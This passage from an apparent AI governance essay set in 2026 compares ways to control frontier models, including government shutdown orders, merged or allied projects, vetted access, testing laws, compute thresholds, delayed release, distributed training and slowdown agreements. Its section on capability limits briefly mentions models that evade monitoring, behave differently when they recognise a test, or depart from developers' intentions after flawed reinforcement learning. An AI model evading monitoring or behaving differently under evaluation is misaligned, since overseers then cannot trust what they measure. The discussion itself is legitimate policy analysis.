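Courts acted as a check on the designation, but slowly. Anthropic sued on 9 March and waited more than five months for the first full ruling and more than six for the second. The order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days. A government can therefore switch a model off, extract concessions and switch it back on long before a court decides whether the order was lawful.

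### Chinese open models

A few weeks after Fable 5 came back, officials in Washington considered restricting Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. The Commerce letter had worked on Fable 5 because one company held the only copies of the weights. The government could forbid American firms to host or use K3, but criminals and foreign companies would keep their copies.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) had argued on 1 July that export controls could not stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the US government would do better to regulate its use at home. The signatories of the open-weights letter and Amodei then opposed a ban. Supporters of restrictions could point to the distillation of American models and to the risk of relying on software whose developer answers to the Chinese government.

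No general ban seems to have followed. In November, Reflection AI still cited Kimi K3 as its example of a model that novices can download. The government kept the option of narrower limits, such as restricting which models its own departments and contractors may run. These would be easier to enforce than a general ban.

### Should there be one western project?

A government could take over frontier AI development if letters to individual companies are too crude and don't cover open models. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It considers how a merger would affect racing, security and power.

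Merging western AI companies into a single project would end the race between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. The benefit is smaller if regulation could slow that race without a merger. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

Merging Western AI projects into one could lengthen or shorten the West's lead over China. Pooling chips might speed up the work, and the West could use the longer lead to pause for safety. But China might respond with a merger of its own. If merging saved the United States six months and China eight, the American lead would shrink by two months. Bureaucracy could also slow the Western project, and a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it hard to pause.

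A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could call on the government's best protection. If three companies each have an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 27%, so a merged project would be safer if its own risk stayed below 27%. Forethought thinks a merged project's weights would be harder to steal, but that spies would try harder and start earlier. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings for them to target. Merging might therefore protect weights from criminals but do less to protect them from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

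Forethought is most worried that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the knowledge to expose its misconduct, and no commercial need to sell its best systems to the public. The project and the government would also become less independent of each other, because a president could supervise one project much more closely than five.

Good design could reduce these dangers. For instance, the project might only train and test models, and let many companies adapt them and sell access. But the project would still be a monopoly, and companies could use its models only as long as that policy lasted. Forethought has seen no convincing account of what would stop the project from ignoring the rules once it had enormous power.

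The paper's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good. It considers the question very uncertain and warns against being very confident that centralizing would be good. Its conclusion would change if only a central project could be secure, if regulators could not slow the race between companies, or if China failed to respond. The paper also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks that chance is far higher has more reason to accept a dangerous concentration of power in return for a slower race.

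Forethought disputes the view that high training costs will lead to a merger anyway. It argues that a market has room for a second developer if revenue is more than twice the cost of training. If the market is worth $100 billion a year and training costs $40 billion, two developers who split the revenue each still make a profit. Forethought also suggests limiting a runaway leader's advantage by forcing it to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

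The disputes of 2026 strengthen the worry about power. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and take it to court because it was a separate company. The managers of a national project would work for the government whose orders they might need to refuse. But Forethought relies on the government to regulate several companies well, and the June order showed that the government was willing to intervene but had no reliable way of deciding when to do so.

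### An allied partnership

A merged project could belong to several countries. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in 2024 and posted online in July 2025, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between governments and companies, led by the United States and including its allies. The partnership would begin with a pilot, attract more investment if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

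The partnership is the last of four institutions. National regulators would first require developers to report large training runs and assess their risks, and might eventually have to approve each run and release. An international agency would then check that countries enforced similar rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The third institution would be an agreement barring countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips. The partnership would also use chips to reward countries for joining.

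Belfield thinks this could work because so few companies supply the necessary parts. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers in the world, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes. He expects the partnership to be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a project run by a technology company or a single state.

Sharing control among allies answers part of Forethought's objection, since a president could not direct the project alone if other governments had a real say. It also addresses the complaint from Europe in June, when one government's order cut off users in every allied country. But the US would lead the partnership, and if Washington kept the power to cut members off, they would be little safer than Anthropic's customers were. Once the partnership had absorbed the other projects, the West would also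 have no independent developer to expose the partnership's mistakes. China might see little difference between an American project and an American alliance, especially as Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until last.

The plan also assumes that frontier AI will keep requiring vast amounts of computing power. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for the plan. Kimi K2.5 nearly caught up with GPT-5 using far less computing power, so although the partnership could control who reached a new capability first, it might have trouble controlling who caught up later.

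### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the United States representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a single international authority that would own or manage the world's uranium mines and all potentially dangerous nuclear plants. The authority would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

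The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and refused to give up its veto. It abstained when the commission voted on the plan that December, and the plan never took effect. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. An agreement on AI would raise the same problem of who gives something up first. A leading country would want inspections before it shared its models, while a trailing country would fear that inspections would keep it behind.

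The comparison fails in other ways. In 1946 only one government had the bomb, so that government could offer to hand it over. Private companies in at least two countries build frontier AI, and hundreds of millions of people use their products for ordinary work, which makes it far harder to restrict. Inspectors can measure uranium at the mine and as it passes through an enrichment plant, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another in minutes. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because they are scarce and hard to make. An authority that controlled them could limit new training runs, but it could not recover models that people had already downloaded.

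## Arrangements between monopoly and free release

Most practical proposals fall between an international authority that owns all advanced AI, which would be close to a monopoly, and a world where every developer publishes its weights, which would have no gatekeeper. The table compares six of these proposals by who decides on access, who can overrule that decision, what harm the arrangement mainly prevents and how it can fail.

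| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can overrule them | Harm prevented | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access with appeals | Developer, under published rules | Outside appeal body | Misuse by strangers, arbitrary refusals | Impostors get in, or open models catch up |
| Compulsory testing | Regulator | Courts | Release of models with detectable dangers | Tests miss the danger, or the law misses the model |
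| Delayed open release | Developer or regulator | Courts, until the weights are out | Attacks before defenders are ready | The delay is too short or never ends |
| Public models and computing | Public body | Legislature | Dependence on a few companies | The models fall behind, or politicians misuse them |
| Limits agreed among developers | The developers | Competition authorities, courts | Reckless racing | Cheating or collusion |
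| Divided authority | Several bodies with different powers | One another | Abuse by a single gatekeeper | Deadlock |

### Vetted access with rules and appeals

Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, described the general design in *Structured access* (2022). The developer keeps the model and lets people use it, but restricts what they can do and stops them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or copying the model. Shevlane considered the objection that this centralises power and replied that an outside body or a government could set the rules instead of the developer.

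In Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote the rules and chose the members. Under a fairer version, a hospital that wanted a restricted model would know the criteria in advance, get a decision with reasons by a fixed date, and be able to appeal to someone the developer doesn't pay.

Appeals can correct wrongful rejections but not wrongful acceptances. Suppose 100,000 organisations apply, one in a thousand is a front for criminals, and the checks catch 95% of the fronts but wrongly reject 2% of honest applicants. Five criminal groups get in, and 1,998 honest organisations are left out. Nobody will appeal against the five wrongful acceptances, so the developer has to keep monitoring approved users. Monitoring may be enough for hacking tools, because the developer can cut off a suspicious account early in an attack. It is less reassuring for help with a pathogen, where one group may need only a few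 good answers.

Some users also need more than a model's answers. A safety researcher may want to retrain the model or examine its internal activity, and such access gives a thief more opportunities. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, proposes a matrix that matches each kind of access to its security risks. It also proposes that several groups govern the system together, so that a developer could not use security as an excuse to keep every critic out.

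### Compulsory testing

Vetting works only for closed models. Testing before release can also cover open ones, as Amodei proposed in July, but the tester has to examine each kind as people will use it. The tester should run a closed model with its filters on, but should give a skilled team some time and money to remove an open model's safeguards before measuring what it can do. Even then, attackers will have years to improve on that team's methods.

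The European Union comes closest to such a law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to open models above the threshold. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, run its own evaluations and order a model off the market. But developers do the testing themselves and don't need approval before release.

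The United States has no general federal testing law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and a summary of their risk assessments for each new frontier model, but it does not let the state block a release. Federal officials have relied on pressure. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after the order against Fable 5, OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials had found similar capabilities in the model. American developers therefore face something like compulsory testing, with no published standards for passing.

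Both laws use computing power to decide which models are dangerous enough to cover. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) took 90% to 99% of training computation when Europe drafted its Act, and the amount used was a reasonable guide to a model's ability. Developers now get much of their improvement from later training and distillation, which the legal calculations often leave out. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early that frontier AI laws around the world relied on the weakening link between pretraining computation and ability.

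By 2026 the thresholds were missing important models. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than that to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, falls below even the European threshold. The Commission can designate such a model individually, but only after someone notices it. Giving every widely used model a cheap screening test would catch more of these models than lowering the threshold, which would also cover many harmless ones.

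### Publishing later

A developer can also keep a model closed at first and publish the weights once defenders have had time to prepare. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. It released the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Security researchers also delay publication when they find a software flaw. Google's Project Zero normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before revealing it.

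The delay can end on a fixed date or when a condition is met. A fixed date commits the developer to publishing, but defenders may not be ready by then. A condition, such as nine in ten hospitals having installed the relevant fixes, suits the purpose of the delay better but lets a developer that never wanted to publish wait for ever. One compromise would be to set a date and require the developer to convince an outside body with evidence before extending it.

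The earlier head-start calculation suggests that several months could be enough for well-organised defenders of software. But the delay helps only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. If a rival does so after six months, a company that waits a year gives defenders only six months of protection. For biology, perhaps no delay is long enough, in which case a developer should remove the dangerous knowledge from the model before publishing it, or not publish it at all.

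### Public models and a research commons

Even fair rules about access leave the public dependent on whoever builds the models. Switzerland has tried to reduce that dependence. In September 2025 two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, a language model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. They released the weights, training data and code, so outsiders can trace a strange answer to its source, which most open models don't allow. They also left out text from websites whose owners had opted out.

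The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. A standard approximation puts the training computation at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is slightly more than the estimate for Kimi K2.5, released a few months later, yet Kimi was close to the frontier and Apertus was far behind it. More chips alone would therefore not be enough for a public laboratory to catch up. Moonshot used a more efficient design and much more training after the first stage, and may have gained from distillation, which a public body would find harder to justify.

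Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wrote *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* in the summer of 2026 in response to Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5. He objected less to the decision itself than to the company having "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He proposes a research commons, shared by universities, companies and public bodies, where leading scientists could do frontier research without joining a private laboratory. It would need enormous computing power, access to the best models, permanent staff, and money from governments and philanthropists.

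Konwinski considers serious misuse a real danger and doesn't support openness regardless of the consequences. He argues that more researchers should study the danger, because medicine and aviation became safer when people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. His model is the early internet. Telecom and computing companies had strong incentives to turn it into a closed system, but it stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it without permission.

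The internet analogy is weak on cost, because anyone could adopt Cerf's protocols almost for free, whereas Konwinski puts the cost of a new frontier model in the billions. He concedes that the commons would not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that scarcity will push its researchers towards methods the companies have overlooked. In 2025 the European Commission announced that it wanted to raise €20 billion for a group of very large public-private AI computing centres, far less than OpenAI alone committed to computing power for 2026.

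A commons could still be a valuable check even if it never had the most advanced models. Its scientists could test companies' claims, train models to study why safeguards fail, and advise a parliament without a developer's invitation. But if it built a dangerous model, it would need its own rules for who could use it, an appeal process, and protection from any government that threatened its funding to get favourable answers.

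### Training spread across many sites

A group without a giant data centre might also pool computers from many places. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on different pieces of text and combine their results after every step. This requires extremely fast connections, so developers put the chips in one building or in a few sites joined by private cables. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its best model of 2023, across several of its own data centres.

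In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a training method that needs much less communication between sites. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for, say, 500 steps. The sites then send one another the overall change in their weights, average those changes, and continue from the shared result.

Suppose a model has 72 billion weights of two bytes each, making a full update 144 gigabytes, and each training step takes ten seconds. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection needs 19 minutes to send the update. If the sites exchanged updates after every step, the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time. Exchanging updates every 500 steps cuts the idle time to 19%, and also compressing them a hundredfold cuts it to almost nothing.

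Covenant-72B was the largest such run over the public internet reported by March 2026. It had 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the same approximation, its training took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about one and a half times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-5 took roughly 140 times as many operations as Covenant-72B, and even Kimi K2.5 took twelve times as many. Volunteers are therefore years behind the frontier in scale, though a well-funded company or state could use the same methods with far better equipment.

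Spread-out training is a problem for any rule that relies on finding large data centres. An inspector can easily find 100,000 chips in one place because they use as much electricity as a small city. If the same chips are split among 100 sites, each site looks like an ordinary server room, and each may be in a different country and below the size at which its owner must report it. There may also be no company to fine and no single place to shut the training down. Controls on chip sales would still work, since somebody has to buy the chips, but regulators would have to track who owns and rents them as well as where the large data centres are.

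### Agreements to slow down

In late July 2026, employees of rival frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI research, meaning AI that develops better AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In an early tally, 546 signatures came from Anthropic, or 9.8% of its staff, compared with 3.3% of staff at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind.

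Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone, thought the statement played down the danger. He wrote that calling a good future "not guaranteed" was like saying the same of a bridge that many engineers expected to collapse.

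The problem the signatories describe is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each value slowing down together at 3 and racing each other at 2. If one races while the other slows, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so they end up with 2 each although both would prefer 3. A penalty changes this. If an inspector catches a racer with probability d and fines it F, racing stops paying when

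d × F > 1

If the racer had a 25% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be more than 4, which is the most the racer could hope to gain in total. Better inspection allows a smaller fine. Experts told Nolan that this is why the companies want a neutral, government-backed body to verify a slowdown.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argue that common rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind, and say OpenAI's pause in September hurt its competitive position.

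Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The proposal therefore gives no values for d and F in the calculation above. Downes (2026), in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive of a first draft, but OpenAI has had time to work on the missing details. Its leaders called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems in 2023, in *Governance of superintelligence*, and admitted that they did not yet know how to design it.

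### What a limit should measure

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the test text has N tokens, then

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ and perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives 50% has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that the other methods mainly put it to use. He published OpenAI's figures as a first step, although they show competitors where the company stands.

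Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but found three faults with perplexity as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details.

Perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower perplexity than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model.

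A developer could also cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from its developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

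Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight models that reason before answering, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the open frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for closed models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would carry over neatly, since companies under a cap would put more effort into everything it didn't cover.

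Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the dangers but are harder to measure, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Perplexity, by contrast, gives an inspector a single number to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several, which is roughly Kaplan's position too.

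Any limit also has to apply before release. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased internal models from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. If a limit covered only products on sale, developers could keep the strongest AI to themselves, and researchers who study coups worry about that kind of exclusive access.

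### Restraint or a cartel?

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, expected a coordinated slowdown to raise "a host of eg antitrust issues" (quoted by Mowshowitz). In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. A society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978.

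European law bans agreements that limit technical development, though it can allow those whose benefits reach consumers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement among AI developers would suppress a danger rather than a safety improvement, but a regulator would have to be sure of that.

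Developers can lower the legal risk. Kaplan describes a scheme in which each company adopts a common limit on its own. This is safer than signing an agreement, although a court might infer a secret agreement if the companies all moved together. Asking for a law is safer still, because US law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government, even when they would profit from the law. Congress could then set the limit itself, or exempt a narrow safety agreement from antitrust law and let officials attend the companies' meetings.

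Even a legal agreement on a limit could entrench the companies that made it. Followers would catch up while the leaders waited, so the leaders would have every reason to demand that the limit bind the followers too, and the conditions for going beyond it could favour the leaders. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A company with a closed service can offer to monitor its model, but the developer of an open model cannot, however safe the model is. Such a rule could effectively ban open frontier models even though nobody had voted for a ban.

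The same OpenAI post says competition helps "prevent a concentration of power", and OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* rejects a world in which one company or oligopoly controls the economy. To meet OpenAI's own standard, the proposed limits would have to restrict the leading companies' internal use as tightly as their rivals' releases. They would also have to give open developers a way to qualify, such as by proving they had removed a dangerous ability. Someone other than the leading companies would have to judge the evidence.

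### Dividing authority

Constitutions limit the concentration of power by dividing it among different bodies. *The Digital Gorilla* applies this idea to AI. It treats advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power in society, alongside the people, the state and companies, without claiming that they are conscious or deserve rights. It examines how each of the four affects the others' power, including economic power and power over what people know, and recommends checks among them at several levels of government. Its proposals assume a liberal democracy, so they offer little help where one party already controls the courts.

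In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers criticises activists who want communities to own and run small AI models in place of corporate ones. He says these activists rarely explain who counts as the community, or how to stop its most organised members from taking over. He also argues that communities could not pay for the computers, set common standards and settle disputes by voluntary agreement alone.

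Chalmers prefers the approach of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people share fisheries, forests and water. The arrangements that lasted for centuries put local users in charge, used several overlapping ways to catch cheats, and sent problems the locals could not solve to a higher level. In Valencia, farmers' associations divide the water in each canal, and a tribunal that has met weekly for at least five centuries settles disputes between them.

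For AI, Chalmers would have cancer doctors govern the use of AI in cancer medicine, because they learn what works by using it. A medical board could refuse to license a practice built on unsafe tools, an insurer could charge it more, and a hospital's buyer could choose another product. AI companies would then have to satisfy many bodies instead of capturing one regulator. States, alone or together, would handle the security of frontier model weights and set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarises the argument as a case for decentralisation inside a framework that can "step in when things go wrong", which fits the role Chalmers gives to states.

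One reader of the essay objected that Ostrom's fishermen wanted to preserve the fishery, whereas taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars might call them unsafe to save their own jobs. Professional bodies therefore need oversight too, perhaps from a court that can ask for evidence. Chalmers also admits that checks on how AI is used cannot undo the concentration of its development in a few laboratories.

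Dividing authority can slow a decision when speed matters, and giving every body a veto would block many good decisions. The rules can instead require more agreement for decisions that are harder to undo. A single official might be allowed to suspend a model for a week on incomplete evidence, but need an independent tribunal's consent to extend the suspension. Publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities is irreversible, so it might need prior approval from a majority of several independent judges. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department could still have switched off Fable 5 in June, but after a week it would have had to explain to a tribunal why the model should stay offline if others on the market could do the same thing.
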